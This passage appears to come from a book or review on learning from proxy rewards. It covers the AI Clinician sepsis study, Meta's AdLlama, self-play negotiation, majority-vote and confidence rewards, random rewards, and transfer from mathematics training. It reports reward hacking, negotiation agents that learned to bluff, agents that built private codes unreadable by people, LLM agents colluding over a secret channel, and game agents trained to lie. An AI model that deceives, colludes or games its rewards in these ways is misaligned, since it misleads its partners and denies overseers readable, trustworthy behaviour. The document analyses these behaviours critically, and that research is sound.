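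Each of these conditions can easily fail. If the agent drills students on old test papers, their scores may rise by ten points while their chance of graduating stays the same. This would be reward hacking, so training makes it especially likely. If the agent talks a discouraged student out of leaving, it improves the student's chance of graduating but earns no reward. And if students from richer families both score higher and graduate more often, part of the five points comes from family wealth, and even good teaching will raise graduation rates by less than the records suggest.

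The school can check the substitute measure by running an experiment and waiting to see which students graduate. But a measure that worked for one way of teaching may fail for another, and an agent that learns by trial and error keeps changing how it teaches.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn from records how to treat patients, a system for choosing doses in intensive care. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

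The researchers took 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of one American teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering program used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another and used the counts to build a simulated patient. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The algorithm then worked out the best action for every state. The researchers built 500 versions with different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated reward.

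The researchers then tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The weighted records gave a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. A value of 84.5 means that roughly 8% of patients die, whereas 16.4% of these patients had died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, since 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had all failed, according to the paper.

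The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest when doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. In a paper that Komorowski and Celi co-wrote, Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that this pattern is misleading by finding it for a policy of random doses and for one of never treating anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses were far from almost any modest recommendation tend to have been very ill. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a 2026 review, also concludes that the association doesn't show that following the model helps patients.

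Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a warning sign in the original results, where giving no drugs at all scored higher than what the doctors had done in most of the 500 versions. They rebuilt the system and plotted its recommendations for one patient. For much of a 15-hour stretch, it recommended no treatment even though the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They attribute this to the weighting, which gives almost no weight to cases where the agent departs from the doctors, so an agent isn't penalized for a death if it recommends something the doctors didn't do.

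The four-hour steps can also hide why a patient was treated. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, and the record may then show normal pressure and no apparent reason for the drug. Jeter and colleagues didn't have the original code, and they used hourly steps and a sicker group of patients, so their plot is better evidence of what the method can produce than of what the AI Clinician would have advised.

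The learned policy can depend heavily on details of the method. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process on the same data with different random starts for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. When two policies learned from the same records disagree on most treatment choices, either at least one of them often recommends bad treatments or the choice matters less than the scores suggest.

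Jeter and colleagues also object that the reward ignored blood pressure, so the agent couldn't learn the effects that vasopressors have within minutes. Gottesman and colleagues warn that reaching a target blood pressure may not correlate with survival. Both concerns are reasonable, because a reward for survival alone is very sparse and a reward for blood pressure is a proxy that could fail.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a randomised trial of that general approach. The trial assigned 1,000 emergency patients at 51 sites to early vasopressors with restricted fluid, or to more fluid with vasopressors later. Over 90 days, patients in both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital. The 95% confidence interval for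 the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days.

The trial suggests that the AI Clinician's general preference for vasopressors is unlikely to bring a large benefit, but it doesn't refute the AI Clinician. It gave everyone in a group the same general strategy, whereas the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient, and it was too small to rule out a moderate difference in deaths. The trial also shows how a substitute reward can mislead. Fluid on the lungs affected 0.6% of the early vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group, so an agent rewarded for avoiding this early complication would have strongly preferred vasopressors, even though they didn't increase days alive and out of hospital.

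The policy itself still seems to lack a randomised test. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* listing describes a study of about 64 patients to test whether the system could run in real time, in preparation for a large trial. The study's registry entry was last updated in February 2023 and gives its status as unknown.

A later system showed a similar weakness in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system's advice against the records of 6,928 patients. The advice looked better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, so a good average score can hide bad advice for the patients who most need help. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians one of three types of advice on six complex cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations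 from the model made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who got a less prescriptive type of advice. Always following the simple recommendations would have been right only 31.8% of the time.

### Ads that differ only in their text

Meta's AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for Facebook ads, had much better records to learn from. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes its training. Advertisers had long been able to enter several texts for one ad, with the same picture, title and target audience. Comparing two texts for the same bakery ad reveals more about wording than comparing a bakery's ad with a bank's, because it removes most of the other reasons people click on one and not the other.

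The researchers collected about 7 million such pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. They cared more about purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data would have been much noisier, so they used clicks as an early substitute.

A reward model fitted to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula picked the better text in new pairs only about 57% of the time. The labels are noisy, which limits the accuracy a model can reach, even though each text had at least 2,000 views. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and 2,000 views each, the better one gets the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time. With millions of pairs, a model can still learn from a weak signal.

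The pairs don't remove all confounding. Facebook's software tries to find the text that works best, so it doesn't show the texts at random, and it may have shown one of them to people who were more likely to click. The reward model could also be hacked. Its scores kept rising during training, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues chose a version of the ad-writing model from before the decline, using a second reward model and a small number of human comparisons.

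In a randomised test over ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, so part of the gain may have come from giving Facebook's software more versions to choose from, even if the average text was only slightly better.

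This test is the main reason to trust AdLlama more than the AI Clinician. The advertisers were split into groups at random, so any confounding left in the pairs couldn't have produced the difference between the groups. The records were also better suited to learning. An ad text is a single decision, so there was no long sequence of decisions to match, and thousands of people reacted to each text, whereas each patient provides only one outcome, survival or death. Mistakes were also less serious for Meta, because a bad ad mostly wastes the advertiser's money, while a hospital needs good evidence before it can try a new policy on patients.

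The test didn't measure purchases. A text that promises too much could attract clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the product, and AdLlama would have been rewarded for it. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese search company Baidu, rewarded text for its predicted rate of conversions per view. Conversions are purchases or whatever else the advertiser wants. The researchers trained one network to predict both clicks and conversions, so that the plentiful clicks helped it learn about the rarer conversions. There were also rewards for quality and variety, and penalties for misleading claims. In live use, conversions per view were 9.19% higher than with Baidu's existing system.

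## Can agents reward one another through language games and negotiation?

Records cover only past decisions, but two agents playing a game can produce as many new ones as developers have the compute to run. In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model. A program applies the rules to determine who did better, typically giving the winner +1 and the loser −1, and training updates the model from both sides of the game. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, unlike the result of a debate before a judge or of El and Zou's contests for an audience.

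### An opponent that improves with the learner

A beginner that always loses to an expert gets the same score every time, so it learns nothing from the score. If the learner plays against a copy of itself instead, its opponent is always about the right strength.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card version of poker) and Simple Negotiation (a trading game). Against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model won none of its games after 16 training steps and 62.5% of them after 384. In self-play, its wins and losses stayed nearly even, as it won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

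An even win rate in self-play doesn't measure how good the model has become, so developers also have to test it against other models. Across six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, up from 18.7% before training, but the ordinary instruction-trained version of the model already won 57.6%.

A player's position can affect their chance of winning, so the reward has to account for it. Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe wins 70% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of +0.4. Liu and colleagues subtract a separate running average of rewards for each position, so a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player an advantage of 1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

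Self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such a game guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so an agent that finds it by playing itself can safely use it against strangers. When players can gain together, a good strategy depends on the partner. Suppose two players each choose to meet at the station or the café, and each earns a point if they choose the same place. Copies that always choose the café score perfectly with each other, so more self-play would never reveal that they get nothing with people who go to the station.

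### Dividing a book and two hats

Most negotiations are partly competitive and partly cooperative. Suppose A and B have to divide one book and two hats. A values the book at 6 and each hat at 2, while B values the book at 2 and each hat at 4. Neither knows the other's values, and both get zero if they can't agree.

| Division | A's points | B's points | Joint total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
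| A gets the book, B both hats | 6 | 8 | 14 | −2 |
| A gets the book and a hat, B a hat | 8 | 4 | 12 | +4 |
| A gets both hats, B the book | 4 | 2 | 6 | +2 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, use one formula to make a game like this cooperative, competitive or something in between:

A's reward = A's points + λ × B's points

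With λ at 1, both players try to raise the joint total, and the best deal is the one worth 14 in total. With λ at 0, each player cares only about its own points. With λ at −1, the game is zero-sum and A's reward is its lead over B. A would then prefer the wasteful deal worth 6 to the one worth 14. B would refuse it, because ending without a deal is better than being two points behind. Every possible division of these items leaves one side behind, so two perfect players would never agree on a deal.

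A program can compute all these rewards exactly, but a designer chose the values. If A represents a customer who actually values the book at 2, an agent that always gets the book has become good at the wrong task.

### Why negotiators needed human examples

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *Deal or No Deal?*. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people over books, hats and balls, and trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues. They found the network too willing to compromise, so they continued training it by reinforcement learning, with its score as the reward. When they trained both negotiators this way, the conversations drifted away from human language, so they kept one negotiator fixed as an imitator of people and gave the other more imitation training after every four reinforcement updates.

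The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the fixed imitator's 4.2. When each negotiated with people, the trained agent got slightly better deals than the imitator (6.4 points compared with 6.2) but reached a deal less often (67.3% of the time compared with 76.5%). Counting failed negotiations as zero, it averaged 4.3 points and the imitator averaged 4.7. The trained agent had learned how hard it could push a partner that imitates people, but real people were less accommodating than the imitator.

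Lewis and colleagues also found that agents had learned to deceive by pretending to want an item they didn't value, then giving it up as a supposed concession. In the example, B could insist on the book and then give it up in return for both hats. If B would probably have got only one hat otherwise, the bluff raises its score from 4 to 8. Nobody programmed this behaviour. The reward counts only the items, so an agent scores the same whether it wins a hat by lying or by arguing honestly.

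The problem of unfamiliar partners also arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. DORA, an agent trained without human data, became superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version. But according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), it played the seven-player game poorly with agents other than itself. Players could not talk to one another in this version, so the problem was in DORA's moves.

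Human data helped. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that an agent did better against human-like players if training stopped early, or if the part that proposed moves stayed as it was after learning from human games. Later agents used a penalty for departing from human play:

objective = expected score − β × distance from human play

A β of zero gives pure self-play, and a very large β gives pure imitation. Values in between let an agent look for stronger moves that still make sense to human allies. Meta's Cicero (2022) then played the full game, including conversation. It combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm and reached human-level play, again with human data as an anchor.

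Modern language models start with far more knowledge of human language, which makes drift less immediate. Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 negotiate against itself 500 times per round, for up to ten rounds. After each round, they trained it to imitate its own above-average dialogues. The table shows its average scores before training and the highest averages it reached.

| Reward | Playing a copy | Playing people |
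|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Joint total (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The gains carried over to games with people, but they came mostly from the model learning to follow the rules, stop inventing items and finish the negotiation, rather than from better bargaining. With each player rewarded for its own points, the share of self-play games that ended in a valid deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. For a model already trained on 300 human negotiations, two rounds of self-play raised its score against people only from 4.8 to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly.

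In the zero-sum version, the model learned to reach agreements with its copy, but it didn't improve against GPT-4 and often couldn't reach a deal with people. One explanation is that the best policy in such a game may be to refuse every deal, which wouldn't help an agent learn to find a good one.

### Do simple games teach general reasoning?

Some researchers use games mainly to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) used Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unwittingly. The attacker can't say the word first. If the word is "winter", the attacker might ask when people go skiing. The defender wins by announcing the right word, and loses by saying it by accident or guessing wrong. A program can score the game by checking the dialogue for the word.

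SPIRAL made the boldest claim of this kind. After training on its three games and no mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0 to 44.5 on average across eight mathematics, science and general knowledge benchmarks. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the average to 43.4. Liu and colleagues think the model learns habits from the games, such as working through cases. For example, a player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can reason that folding loses one chip while calling always loses two. Late in training, the model worked through cases about as often in mathematics (71%) as in games (72%). The habit of calculating expected values carried over much less, appearing far less often in mathematics (28%) than in games (78%).

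The gain depended heavily on the starting model. It was 10.1 points for a larger Qwen base model and 8.0 for OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra training, but 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model that had already learned to reason. This matters because random rewards can raise some models' scores. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, whereas Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

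In Liu and colleagues' controls, training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, which suggests that not just any reward would have worked. Fixed model opponents helped less than self-play. Imitating 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the average to 39.7, a gain about half as large as self-play's. They didn't test whether the same effort spent on ordinary reasoning problems would have worked as well.

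Later work also found a gain, but a smaller one. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's code on the same base model, and its scores on the same eight benchmarks imply an average gain of 4.4 points. The gain may be smaller because the model was trained less, using about 30 GPU-hours compared with about 200 in the original. *Stratagem*'s own method gained about 10 points, but it added a reward from GPT-4 for abstract and coherent reasoning, so the game was no longer the only source of reward. Some of these benchmarks are also very small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the doubling from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers.

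In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-4B, which already reasons well, and added the cooperative card game Hanabi. Their SPIRAL baseline rose from 60.7 to 63.8 across seven benchmarks, but the whole gain came from two of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, every model trained on games did worse than the original when working alone.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) has the best control. It had a language model write 26 new games, and kept each one only if a second model, working from the same description, wrote a program that gave the same results. Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated an equal amount of text from Qwen3-32B playing SPIRAL's three games or solving ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows the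 average over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SPIRAL's games | Ordinary reasoning problems | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 |

For three of the four models, SPIRAL's games were about as good as ordinary problems, and a wider range of games was slightly better. For Mistral-Nemo, SPIRAL's games didn't help, while ordinary problems added more than 10 points. Self-play then added 0.2 to 1.9 points with SPIRAL's games, and 0.3 to 2.8 points with the new games and a better way of estimating advantages.

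The transfer is probably real, but competition explains only part of it. Much of the gain seems to come from practice at writing out careful reasoning, which a model can also get from a stronger model's text. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training on puzzles improved an OLMo model's mathematics without any opponent. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) used specialised board-game networks for the self-play and turned their search records into text. A language model trained on that text rose from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, although the size of the gain again depended on the base model. One clear advantage of games over ordinary problems is that nobody has to write an answer key.

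### Negotiators trained on their payoff

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, tested whether a payoff can teach bargaining by training four Gemma 4 models as sellers. Each negotiation covered a contract with seven to ten terms, such as price and delivery. The seller's reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how good the contract was for it, or −0.3 if there was no deal. Badly formatted or very long negotiations reduced the reward slightly. The buyers were fixed OpenAI models, so this wasn't self-play, and only one side learned, as in *Deal or No Deal*.

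The researchers tested the sellers in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. When all the sellers were trained with the same settings, larger models gained more, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.078 for the largest. A 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525 before training and 0.601 after training at a higher learning rate. Even its score before training was above those of Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role.

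The larger sellers learned to open with an ambitious offer. At the higher learning rate, the 12-billion-parameter model proposed specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, and the 31-billion-parameter model did so in nearly 100%, compared with at most 26% for untrained models. If accepted unchanged, these offers would have earned about 0.75, roughly 0.13 more than the final deals did. Human negotiators commonly use this tactic too, but the study doesn't establish that it caused the gains.

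Other work found similar changes. In one case from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), an untrained model acting as a buyer had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 but paid the full $275. After training on payoffs, models conceded less easily, and phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of messages. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter negotiator earned more than twice the reward of much larger general models, including GPT-5.4.

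Most of these partners were language models, which may be easier to persuade than people, or persuadable in different ways. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest sellers, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, shows the danger. Its average score across two buyers rose, but the gain came mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, the buyer from the same family as its training partners. It also began 53% of its messages with "I appreciate", and 92% of them contained stray fragments of computer code.

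### Codes, cycles and collusion

Agents that both gain from cooperating can develop a private code. In the book-and-hats game, two copies could learn that "lovely weather" means "I want the hats". They would quickly find the deal worth 14, but the score wouldn't show that no person could follow their conversation. Liao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents invented such codes. Private codes also make self-play scores in cooperative games hard to interpret. For Hanabi, Yuan and colleagues report how well the model plays with a copy of itself, which doesn't show how well it would play with a person.

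In competitive games, strategies can cycle. If a policy always plays rock, its next version learns paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the record looks like steady progress. A win rate slightly above 50% against a recent copy, as in SPIRAL, could reflect either improvement or a cycle, which is another reason to test against outside opponents. Developers can also make the learner play a mixture of its older versions, so that it loses games if it forgets how to beat rock.

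Training on a game can also stall. In Don't Say It, a game from *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), each player tries to make the other say a secret word, and the game is a draw if neither does before the turns run out. If both players learn to say very little, every game is a draw and every attempt gets the same reward.

Collusion is possible whenever the players' joint gain comes at the expense of someone else. Suppose two sellers can each supply an item for €60, and a buyer will pay up to €100. Competition pushes the price towards €60. If both sellers always ask €100, each gets about half the sales and earns €40 on every item it sells. Copies of one policy could settle on this price without communicating, and the payoff would reward them for it. Models also collude readily when they have the means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in a bluffing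 game had a secret channel, and about 80% of their messages revealed their cards, though they hadn't learned to do this from the game's payoff.

Some games require deception. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and win by persuading the others that they are villagers. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have trained agents for Werewolf and the similar game Avalon mostly to win under the games' own rules. An agent that improves at such a game gets better at reading other players and at lying to them, and a win doesn't show how much each skill contributed.

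### What a payoff leaves out

An agent trained on a game's payoff can learn to plan several moves ahead, hold out for better terms, and trade what it values less for what it values more. What it learns about persuasion depends on whom it has to persuade, and even a good negotiating game covers only the consequences its designer included.

Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers lost 0.3 points if they walked away, while the worst possible contract still earned about 0. A seller trained this way should learn to accept terrible terms rather than walk away, even though a real seller can often find another buyer. The reward also didn't count anything that happened after the contract was agreed. A real customer who discovers that the "final offer" was a bluff may not come back, and one who overpaid may want a refund. Designers could add later rounds in which buyers remember how the seller treated them,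 but they would have to decide how forgiving to make those buyers.

Honesty is easier to reward in a game than outside one. The game's designer assigns each agent's values, so a program that can recognise a claim such as "I need the book more than the hats" can check it against those values and subtract points if it is false. In a real negotiation, no one has a list of both sides' private preferences to check claims against.

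## Can a model improve in a field without any outside reward there?

A game's rules determine who did better, but nobody can write such rules for medical advice or business plans. Developers have two ways to manage without a reward from the field itself. They can build a reward out of the model's own outputs, or they can train the model on tasks that a program can check and hope the improvement carries over. Some improvement does seem to carry over from games to mathematics.

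### Rewarding the most common answer

Suppose a model answers the same diagnostic question eight times, giving migraine four times, sinusitis three times and a tumour once. Majority voting gives each migraine answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, although nobody has checked the diagnosis. The method relies on correct answers agreeing with one another more often than wrong ones do.

If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right, and training can make each attempt almost as accurate as the vote. If the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the same training teaches it to give that answer every time.

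He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how this happens. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor k:

new share = k × share / (k × share + 1 − share)

With k at 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on what it already preferred. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's default answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, training only made the model surer of the answer it already gave.

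Voting also needs answers that match. One method groups answers with the same meaning and rewards each by its group's share, so each migraine answer would get 4/8 and each sinusitis answer 3/8. This could work for a diagnosis, but sixteen business plans will usually all be different. If several are similar, it may only be because they are conventional.

### Rewarding confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so developers can reward answers that the model was confident about. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities together. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each scores 0.73. An answer of thirty tokens scores only 0.21, even if each token has a probability of 0.95, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging the model's certainty over the tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards repetition, because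 once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is almost certain.

He and colleagues saw both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A reward that multiplied probabilities led to very short answers, and two rewards based on average certainty led to repetitive ones. Majority voting did better early in training, when it matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They also varied the settings for five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

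Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one run, the researchers deliberately chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on two competition benchmarks. It can't have learned the mathematics from those rewards, so it probably learned something more general, such as how to carry a solution through to an answer.

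He and colleagues recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions at hand. The rewards reduce the need for an outside signal when the model's most common answer is usually right but the model doesn't give it consistently. When the most common answer is wrong, developers need outside evidence to discover the error. Until they do, training makes the right answer rarer and so harder to reward later.

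Having the model check its own answers can work better than rewarding its confidence, provided that checking is much easier than solving. He et al. used puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. When an instruction-trained model's own verdicts served as the reward, its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. However, a proposed business plan is not as easy to check as a sum.

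For open-ended work, *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the model's reasoning. The reward is higher when the reasoning forms a small-world network, in which closely related steps cluster together and only a few links separate any two steps. Without any labels, a model's score on WildBench, a set of varied user requests, rose from 29.9 to 40.3. Its coding score rose from 14.7 to 30.1, and its creative writing score from 51.0 to 57.1. However, this reward also does not depend on content, so a well-organised argument for the wrong treatment would receive the same reward as one for the right treatment.

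Curiosity rewards are nearly the opposite of confidence rewards, since an agent gets them for reaching situations it can't yet predict or has rarely seen. A simple version gives a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a place, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This helps when the real reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would never find it, such as a key hidden several rooms away in a game. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that artificial rewards have helped exploration in many earlier reinforcement learning systems. But an agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a screen of random static, which never becomes predictable. Curiosity can lead a laboratory agent to an experiment nobody has tried, but someone still has to decide which results are valuable.

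### Rewarding reasoning that makes a good answer likely

If someone has already written a good answer, the model can supply the rest of the reward. It reasons about the question, and the software then replaces its answer with the reference answer and measures how probable the model finds that text. In Yu, Ji and colleagues' *RLPR* (2025), the reward is the average probability of the reference answer's tokens, minus the same average when the model hasn't reasoned first. Suppose the reference has three tokens. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 after the reasoning and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 without it:

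reward = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

Averaging the token probabilities, rather than multiplying them, matters because a good answer may use different words from the reference. If the model would have used a synonym for the first of three tokens, that token might have a probability of 0.01 or 0.05. If the other two have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first from 0.01 to 0.05 moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55 but makes the product five times larger.

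Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 when a rule-based checker supplied the reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 35.6 to 42.3, compared with 38.5 with the checker. One likely reason for the difference is that rule-based checkers reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. All seven benchmarks have answer keys, so the results don't show how well the method works for advice or essays.

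JEPO, Tang and colleagues' method, averages the logarithm of the reference answer's probability over different attempts at reasoning. The logarithm heavily penalises reasoning that makes the reference nearly impossible, since the penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 but only 0.7 for 0.5. JEPO did as well as an exact checker on ordinary mathematics problems. On a collection that included written proofs, it did better than training with a checker, which could use only part of the data. Some of that evidence is the probability the model assigns to the reference proofs in the test set, which shows that it has learned to predict such proofs but not that the proofs it writes are valid.

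Neither method needs a checker, but someone still has to write the reference answers. As with other uses of references, reasoning that leads to the expert's treatment gets a higher reward than reasoning that leads to a better one.

Ordinary text can serve as the reference too. In methods that He and colleagues describe, the model reasons before predicting the next words of a document, and the reward depends on how well it predicts them. Medicine and business have plenty of documents, so this source won't run out soon. But the model is rewarded for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes.

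### Why random rewards can work

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards produced a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain and again found no such gain for a Llama model.

When a coin toss decides the reward, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out. One proposed explanation for the gains is the cap on each update. If the cap stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20%, a token at 90% can fall to 72% before the cap applies, but it can't rise by 20% because that would put it above 100%. The cap therefore limits some decreases but no increases for such tokens, so likely tokens become likelier. This would be another form of sharpening, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* draws the same parallel with confidence rewards. Gupta and Joshi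 report that other researchers calculate the effect is too small to explain the gains.

Memorisation may also explain the gains from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The model may only have learned to present its answers in the expected format.

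Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper compared two versions of OLMo-2, whose developers publish copies from throughout its training. One came from the end of general training, and the other had seen a further 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text. Both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, sixteen times each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version gained 0.6.

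The best run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but a developer couldn't count on that result. The average gain in that group of sixteen was only 4.5 points, and identifying the best run requires a test with known answers, which is outside information.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never got above 23%. The model had no problems to solve in either case, so the training must have strengthened behavior that the instruction triggers.

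These results suggest that training can bring out skills a model already has, even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. This is useful where such skills exist. A run with random rewards is therefore also a good control for any new reward source, preferably on more than one model family.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Training in another field avoids these problems, because the reward there can be exact even if the target field has none. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One learned by reinforcement from correct answers. The other two imitated a larger model's solutions, one with the larger model's extended reasoning and one without it. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

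| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation with extended reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation without it | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |

The gains from reinforcement carried over well to other subjects, while imitation damaged skills unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement changing the model less. More than half the gain in the last column comes from one test of answering questions in conversation, which rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. These tests also have answers that a program can check, so they show transfer to other subjects but not to work that can't be checked.

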